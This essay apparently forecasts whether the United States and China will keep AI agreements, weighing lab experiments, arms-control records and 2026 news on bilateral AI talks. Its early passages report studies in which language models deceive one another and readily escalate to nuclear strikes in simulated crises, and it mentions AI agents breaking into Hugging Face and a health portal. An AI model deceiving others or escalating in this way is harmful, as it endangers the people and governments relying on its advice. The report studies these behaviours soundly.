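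The simulated discussions were much less realistic. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when Lamparth and colleagues told the model that the players had to argue. They call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Real advisers' views do make a difference, according to Jost and colleagues' records of presidential meetings. A model that doesn't reflect those views can't help a forecaster judge what a new national security adviser would change.

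Small decisions by the researchers, however, changed the results. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which language models ran eight simulated nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions from negotiation to war. All five models tested tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In another study it describes, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

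Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises totaling more than 300 turns. According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models deceived one another and reasoned about each other's thinking, and each had a recognizable style. All readily crossed nuclear thresholds.

A model can therefore reason in a sophisticated way and still not behave like a government. Both the officials in Pauly's games and real governments since 1945 have held back from nuclear escalation. This contrast with the models isn't conclusive, because the simulated crises may have been more severe than any real one. But a forecaster who used the models' rate of nuclear escalation as an estimate for governments would need a good explanation for why the historical record is so different.

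Payne's simulations were all in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained. If they can, a simulated Chinese leader might keep or break an agreement depending on the language of the researcher's instructions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends model testing to proliferation and arms control, which are closer to an AI agreement than a military crisis is.

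### Testing a model against a government

To show that a model predicts how governments behave, researchers have to compare its predictions with what governments do. Agreement with wargamers would not be enough, because the wargamers may be wrong about governments too.

Past cases are a poor test of a language model's predictions because the outcomes may be in its training data. A model trained on accounts of the Partial Test Ban Treaty can draw on them to predict that the three powers would sign, and may still do so if a researcher changes the countries' names. A fair test would use decisions made after the model's training data ends. Before those decisions were made, the researcher would publish the predictions and the exact instructions given to the model. The test would include every case that met a rule fixed in advance.

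The predictions would also have to beat a forecast that gives every government the same chance of complying. Suppose governments comply with 40 of 50 arms limits. A simulated government that always complies is right 80 percent of the time but misses all ten violations. One way to score forecasts is to average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting compliance as 1 and violation as 0, so lower scores are better. The simulation that always complies scores 0.20. A forecast that gives every government an 80 percent chance of complying scores 0.16, so a model is useful only if it scores below that.

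If a model breaks an agreement in 700 of 1,000 simulations, the researcher knows quite precisely how often that model breaks it under those instructions, but the result may still be far from what a government would do. Running more simulations doesn't make up for the lack of real cases. Trying several models, languages and wordings would at least show how much the result depends on the researcher's choices.

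It would be easier to show that a language model can predict which way a change shifts officials' choices than to show that it can predict how often they make a given choice. Researchers could have a model predict how stricter inspections or a more hawkish adviser would change officials' choices, then run the experiment on officials who hadn't seen the prediction. If the model's predictions were right in several such experiments, researchers would be justified in using it to screen ideas before recruiting officials, who are scarce. Relying on it for more than screening would require evidence from real negotiations.

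Researchers can also use a language model in two ways, and each needs its own test. They can have it play a foreign minister and count how often it cheats, or ask it for the probability that the minister's government will cheat. The crisis simulations test only the first use. A model that plays the minister poorly could still forecast well, since it can draw on past cases without having to behave like the people in them.

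Lamparth and colleagues expect states to have incentives to try language models in war planning and crisis decisions. If officials start to rely on models for advice, the models' own tendencies will matter even if they don't resemble any government's. A forecaster would then want to know which model a ministry uses, what instructions the ministry gives it, and how often officials overrule its advice.

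## Which evidence should change a forecast of defection

Others can check a forecast of defection only if it names the state, the obligation, the deadline and the acts that count as defection. Nobody could score a forecast that China or the United States "will defect on AI", because almost anything either government did would fit it.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Under a hypothetical treaty that limits the size of AI training runs, a forecaster could predict that "within three years, the treaty's inspectors will report that State A has exceeded the limit." This forecast can be scored because it specifies the deadline, the violation and who must report it, all of which "State A will cheat" leaves out.

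The probability also depends on whether the forecast is worded to cover all violations or only reported ones. If State A has a 70 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and inspectors would catch and report half of all violations, the forecast for a reported violation should be 35 percent, not 70.

The starting probability, or prior, should come from data on comparable cases, such as how often states have kept similar agreements. If it comes from a payoff table instead, the analyst's choice of payoffs largely determines the forecast before she looks at any evidence.

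### Discounting a laboratory finding

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that State A will defect is 70 percent, and a new experiment finds that players in State A's position usually keep their agreements. The finding may not apply to State A's decision. Let t be the transfer probability, the chance that a laboratory finding bears on the state decision being forecast.

If the finding transfers, a result like this has probability 0.8 where the state would cooperate and 0.2 where it would defect. If it doesn't transfer, the result has probability 0.5 either way. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

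P(result | state would cooperate) = 0.8t + 0.5(1 − t)

P(result | state would defect) = 0.2t + 0.5(1 − t)

When t is 0.2, the probability of the evidence is 0.56 under cooperation and 0.44 under defection. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.79 for defection against cooperation. The prior odds of defection are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by 0.79 gives odds of 1.83, or a probability of about 65 percent.

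| Transfer probability | Forecast of defection after the result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 | 37% |

To estimate t, a forecaster can ask whether the finding would still hold if the people, treatments, outcomes and settings changed. If she puts the probabilities that it would at 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, and treats them as independent, t is their product, about 0.2. The experiment then loses most of its influence on the forecast, even though none of the four probabilities is especially low.

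The forecast also depends on the 0.5, the probability of the result without transfer. Students cooperate fairly often in many games, so a cooperative result might have been likely whether or not it has anything to do with states. If that probability is 0.9, the forecast falls to 49 percent rather than 45 percent when t is 0.8.

A surprising result should also make the forecaster less sure that the experiment transfers. If her prior for defection is 70 percent, an experiment that transfers would produce this result only 38 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), compared with 50 percent for one that doesn't. Her probability that the experiment transfers should therefore drop from 0.8 to 0.75. The forecasts in the table already include this discount, so she shouldn't apply it again.

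### Many studies with the same flaw

Suppose five experiments find the same thing and each has a transfer probability of 0.2. Someone who treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 0.79 five times and arrive at a probability of 41 percent.

This is wrong if all five experiments used anonymous students who played alone for a few dollars. Once one such experiment has found cooperation, the next will probably find it too, whatever State A does. Each repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the forecast should stay near 65 percent.

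Repeating the experiment helps to rule out a fluke in the first sample. But suppose repetition made the laboratory finding perfectly reliable, so that if the finding transfers, the result is certain where the state would cooperate and impossible where it would defect. With t still at 0.2, the probability of the result becomes 0.6 if the state would cooperate and 0.4 if it would defect, and the forecast falls only to 61 percent. More student samples can't lower it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether we can learn anything about State A from students.

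A second piece of evidence is more useful if its weakness differs from the first's. If two findings each have a 0.2 probability of transferring, and would fail to transfer for unrelated reasons, the forecast of defection falls to 59 percent. This is why the agreement between experiments and crisis records on mediation helped, even though neither was conclusive.

Studies can share a flaw that is hard to see from a list of publications. In *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, Hafner-Burton describes recruiting more than 100 American elites over almost two years, through personal contacts and their introductions. Papers on how elites bargain and which treaties they like seem to draw largely on this one group. If people who agree to such requests are unusually cooperative, all of these papers share that sampling bias.

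### Ranking the evidence

| Rank | Kind of evidence | Main reason for its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (strongest) | Conduct in the AI talks themselves | Same governments, same subject, real consequences |
| 2 | States' compliance with comparable agreements | Real governments, but different technology and terms |
| 3 | Officials deciding in groups under instructions | Realistic players and procedure, but no real consequences |
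| 4 | Directions of effect replicated across subject pools | Needs only the direction to survive |
| 5 (weakest) | Cooperation levels among students | Needs every other influence to have the same total effect |

The ranking orders kinds of evidence by how likely they are to bear on the decision, but a highly ranked item may still change the forecast very little. For example, a president's friendly remark at an AI summit concerns the right government and subject, but he would probably make it whether or not he meant to cooperate.

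Student cooperation levels should change a forecast least because they depend on the stakes, how the payoffs are displayed, the number of rounds and much else. With a transfer probability of 0.05, the result in the example would move the forecast from 70 to 69 percent.

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) found a good candidate for an effect whose direction has been replicated. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, they asked 509 students and 92 American policy elites whether they would ratify a trade agreement. The description varied by one sentence, which said either that an independent mechanism would promptly punish any country that broke the rules or that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. Enforcement made the students more willing to ratify, and the elites showed similar patterns. Skill at strategic reasoning had about twice as large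 an effect on willingness to ratify.

That is evidence against the idea that governments will sign only toothless agreements. But the participants read that their country would gain more from joining if others joined and complied, which makes the choice resemble a stag hunt. They expressed a willingness to join but had no opportunity to cheat afterwards, so the finding helps predict whether governments will refuse to join but is very little help in predicting whether they will cheat once they have joined.

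Experiments with officials who decide in groups under instructions come closer to reproducing a real delegation, because they reduce both the subject-pool problem and the aggregation problem. Such experiments are rare, and Druckman's simulated conference with experienced diplomats is one of the closer examples. Hafner-Burton suggests a cheaper remedy: selecting students who reason as strategically as elites do. That removes one known difference between students and officials, but the students still don't answer to a ministry.

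Compliance records rank above all of these because they come from governments that had something to lose. But a record from a treaty that has little in common with an AI agreement can still be worse evidence than a well-designed experiment. For example, how a country behaved under a fisheries agreement has little bearing on whether it would hide a data center.

### Compliance with arms control

Compliance records are hard to interpret mainly because states choose which agreements to join. Suppose a treaty sets a limit that 80 of 100 states would stay within anyway and 20 would exceed, and that the treaty changes no state's behavior. If 76 of the 80 sign, along with 4 of the 20, the treaty will appear to work very well, because 95 percent of signatories will stay within the limit, compared with 20 percent of the other states.

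Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) gave a similar reason for distrusting high compliance. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tested for this problem using a commitment that International Monetary Fund members can make not to restrict certain foreign payments. Earlier research had found that states that made this commitment complied more. After allowing for unobserved differences between the states that made it and those that didn't, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

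The evidence from arms control is more encouraging. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. After using a statistical method meant to account for states' reasons for joining, they still found that states that ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that the treaty does more than attract states that never wanted the bomb. It is not conclusive, because few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons and no statistical adjustment can capture every reason a government has for signing.

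Whether a treaty constrains states or merely attracts those that would comply anyway matters less to a forecaster than to a lawyer. In the example with 100 states, a signature should raise the forecast of compliance from 80 percent to 95 even though the treaty has no effect, because a state that signs is more likely to be one of the 80. But this works only if states are free to stay out. If a reluctant government signs because a rival threatens sanctions, its signature is much weaker evidence that it will comply.

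The nuclear treaty is also a better comparison for some countries than for others. Most of its members agreed to give up weapons they don't have. A country with no advanced AI program could be in a similar position, but the United States and China are already building the technology. The treaty's success should therefore do less to lower a forecast that either will exceed a limit.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals like these usually fail to reach an agreement. A state won't disarm unless it can check that its rival is disarming too. But monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal where the rival's forces are and how to defeat them. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they have no deal, even when both would prefer to stop spending money on weapons. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after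 the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

An AI agreement could easily have the same problem. An inspector with enough access to confirm the size of a training run might also learn how the developer trains its models, which chips it has, and how to sabotage the building. The trade-treaty experiment did not include this risk, because its enforcement mechanism punished violators without requiring anyone to reveal secrets. An effect that had the same direction among students and elites could therefore reverse when the subject is AI.

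Governments can avoid the trade-off by leaving inspections out, but then evasion becomes more likely. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons program after joining it. Biological research, like AI training, takes place indoors and has many legitimate uses. Coe and Vaynman's argument should therefore raise the forecast probability that states will refuse a strict AI agreement. The Soviet case should also make evasion of a lax agreement seem more likely. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result lowers the forecast probability of evasion when an agreement has inspections and the state joined freely.

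### The talks between the United States and China

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a limit on training. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. At the summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to continue the dialogue (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

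These commitments are hard to score. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the US-China channel on AI incidents and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion, or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

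Sources differ even on the date of the next exchange. China's Foreign Ministry said November, InfoCom's account of the White House announcement says by November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says the two sides had agreed on the fourth quarter. A mid-December meeting would be late according to the first two sources but on time according to the third.

UDN also reports that the governments had confirmed November 27 as the date. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. No public confirmation that the exchange took place seems to have appeared by early December.

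Silence of this kind is evidence that a meeting did not take place, but it is not very strong. Suppose a forecaster thought a scheduled meeting had an 85 percent chance of going ahead. She might expect a 20 percent chance of hearing nothing within a week if it went ahead, and a 60 percent chance if the governments postponed it. (These numbers are again illustrative.) A week of silence would then lower her probability that they met to 65 percent. It would be premature to score the missing report as a broken promise.

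A lenient scorer might count the deadline as met without the meeting on the 27th, because Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a speech nine days earlier, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The lenient reading requires that a conversation between presidents count as "the next exchange". If the obligation was a working meeting between officials, it is still unclear whether the two sides will meet the deadline. The forecaster should have chosen between these readings in September.

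### Statements and costly acts

After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China said in its account that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

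Four outlets in different countries carried the story, but all four relied on one interview. Counting them as four confirmations would be the same mistake as counting five student experiments as independent. China's statement is separate evidence, but it supports a vaguer commitment than Bessent's does.

A government with no intention of keeping the agreement would also lose little by announcing it. If a government that meant to comply would make such a statement 95 percent of the time and one that didn't would make it 85 percent of the time, the statement would lower a forecast of defection only from 70 percent to 68. The hand-holding and brief hug that Ng (2026) describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* should also change the forecast little, as should Trump's remark, reported in TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, that he and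 Xi would create shared safety mechanisms.

An act that would harm a cheater is much better evidence. If a government would open a major data center to foreign inspectors half the time when it meant to comply, but only 5 percent of the time when it meant to cheat, seeing it do so would lower the same forecast from 70 percent to 19 percent. Neither government seems to have done anything of this kind.

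The clearest costly act of November was competitive. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says that exporters now need licenses to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

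This rule didn't break any commitment made in September, so scoring it as defection would change what is being forecast. But it shows that Washington will risk sales and retaliation to keep its lead, which should raise the estimated probability that it will refuse limits that would let China catch up. It is weaker evidence about whether either side would answer a call about a runaway AI agent, since both could want that call even during a race.

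China's reaction is also informative, because several talks went ahead after the provocation. From November 18 to 20, the two militaries reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The following week, officials held the first farm talks under the Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed to create in May, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). By contrast, Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan. The countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023, and contacts through it remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

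Continuing to meet after an unwelcome act is better evidence of commitment than meeting when relations are good. It should lower the forecast probability that China will walk out of the AI dialogue over the next chip dispute. But China also had its own reasons to keep talking. One economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thinks Beijing needs Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls. If so, China may stop tolerating such acts once his goodwill is no longer useful.

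The hotline's history is a worse sign for the incident channel, because China suspended the hotline during a crisis, which is when an incident channel would matter most. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The record supports forecasting scheduled meetings separately from communication under pressure, and assigning a much higher probability of defection to the second.

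### Companies are not governments

American companies build and run the AI systems that Washington would have to report on. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

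Suppose companies report 60 of every 100 serious incidents to the US government, which passes on 90 percent of those reports to China. China then hears about 54 incidents. Of the 46 it doesn't hear about, 40 never reached the US government. China might infer a pattern of concealment even though US officials had mostly kept their word. Anyone making a forecast about the channel should therefore specify whether a company's silence counts as defection by its government.

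An AI agent that breaks into a foreign website raises the same issue. VOA mentions the OpenAI agents that got into the AI platform Hugging Face and a separate breach of an Australian government health portal. Neither breach was an act of American policy. But if the United States had promised to report such breaches and then knowingly failed to report one, that failure would be an act of American policy.

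Company restraint doesn't count as state restraint. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI. Trump said the United States opposes global regulation of the technology. Wang's essay should lower the forecast of American refusal only if it changed what Congress or the president did.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a company is following its government's policy or its own. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could get under license, as China tried to build its own supply. The buyers may have been following instructions from Beijing or making ordinary commercial decisions. Only instructions from Beijing would be evidence of how the Chinese government intends to compete.

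### Three forecasts

These probabilities are rough judgments as of early December 2026, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably move any of them.

| Forecast | Probability | Evidence that raises it | Evidence that lowers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither government confirms that US and Chinese officials held a working meeting on AI between November 27, 2026 and March 31, 2027 | 15% | The suspended hotline; the growing dispute over exports | Farm and naval talks continued after the chip rule |
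| If an American company's AI agent disrupts a public service in China before 2028, Washington fails to report it through the channel within three days | 75% | No public definition of an incident; companies may not report; List's market sellers cheated more when they thought nobody was watching | Both sides fear mistaking an accident for an attack |
| By the end of 2028, the United States has not signed an agreement with China that limits training runs and allows inspections | 97% | Coe and Vaynman's trade-off; Trump's opposition to global rules; the chip rule | Enforcement made students more willing to ratify a treaty, and elites showed similar patterns |

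Laboratory findings hardly affect the first forecast, because the governments' own meetings are much more direct evidence. They affect the second only a little, because a government that keeps quiet about an accident may have reasons that List's sellers didn't, such as protecting a company's secrets. The AI race experiment isn't relevant to any of the three forecasts, because its players had no agreement to sign or break.

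The 97 percent forecast of refusal reflects the weight of the evidence about states. In The Straits Times' preview of the talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even with a transfer probability of 0.8 for the enforcement experiment, multiplying the odds of refusal by 0.35, as in the worked example, would lower the forecast only to 92 percent.

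The second forecast could change quickly. A published definition of an incident, named contacts on both sides and an American law requiring companies to report incidents to the federal government within a day would justify lowering it well below 75 percent. A successful test call would justify a smaller reduction, because a state gives up almost nothing by answering a test. Prompt notice of a real and embarrassing accident would be the best evidence for lowering the forecast. The forecast should rise if a newspaper revealed that Washington had known about an accident for a month without telling the other side.

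The first forecast, that the dialogue will collapse, can be tested sooner. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), Trump and Xi plan to meet on December 14 and 15, China will restrict exports of some robots from December 29, and parts of the trade truce expire on January 10. If officials still hold their AI exchange after a lapse in the truce, the estimated probability of collapse should fall more than it would after another friendly summit. If Beijing cancels the exchange in response to a chip rule, that probability should rise, and so should the probability that Beijing will suspend the incident channel in a crisis.
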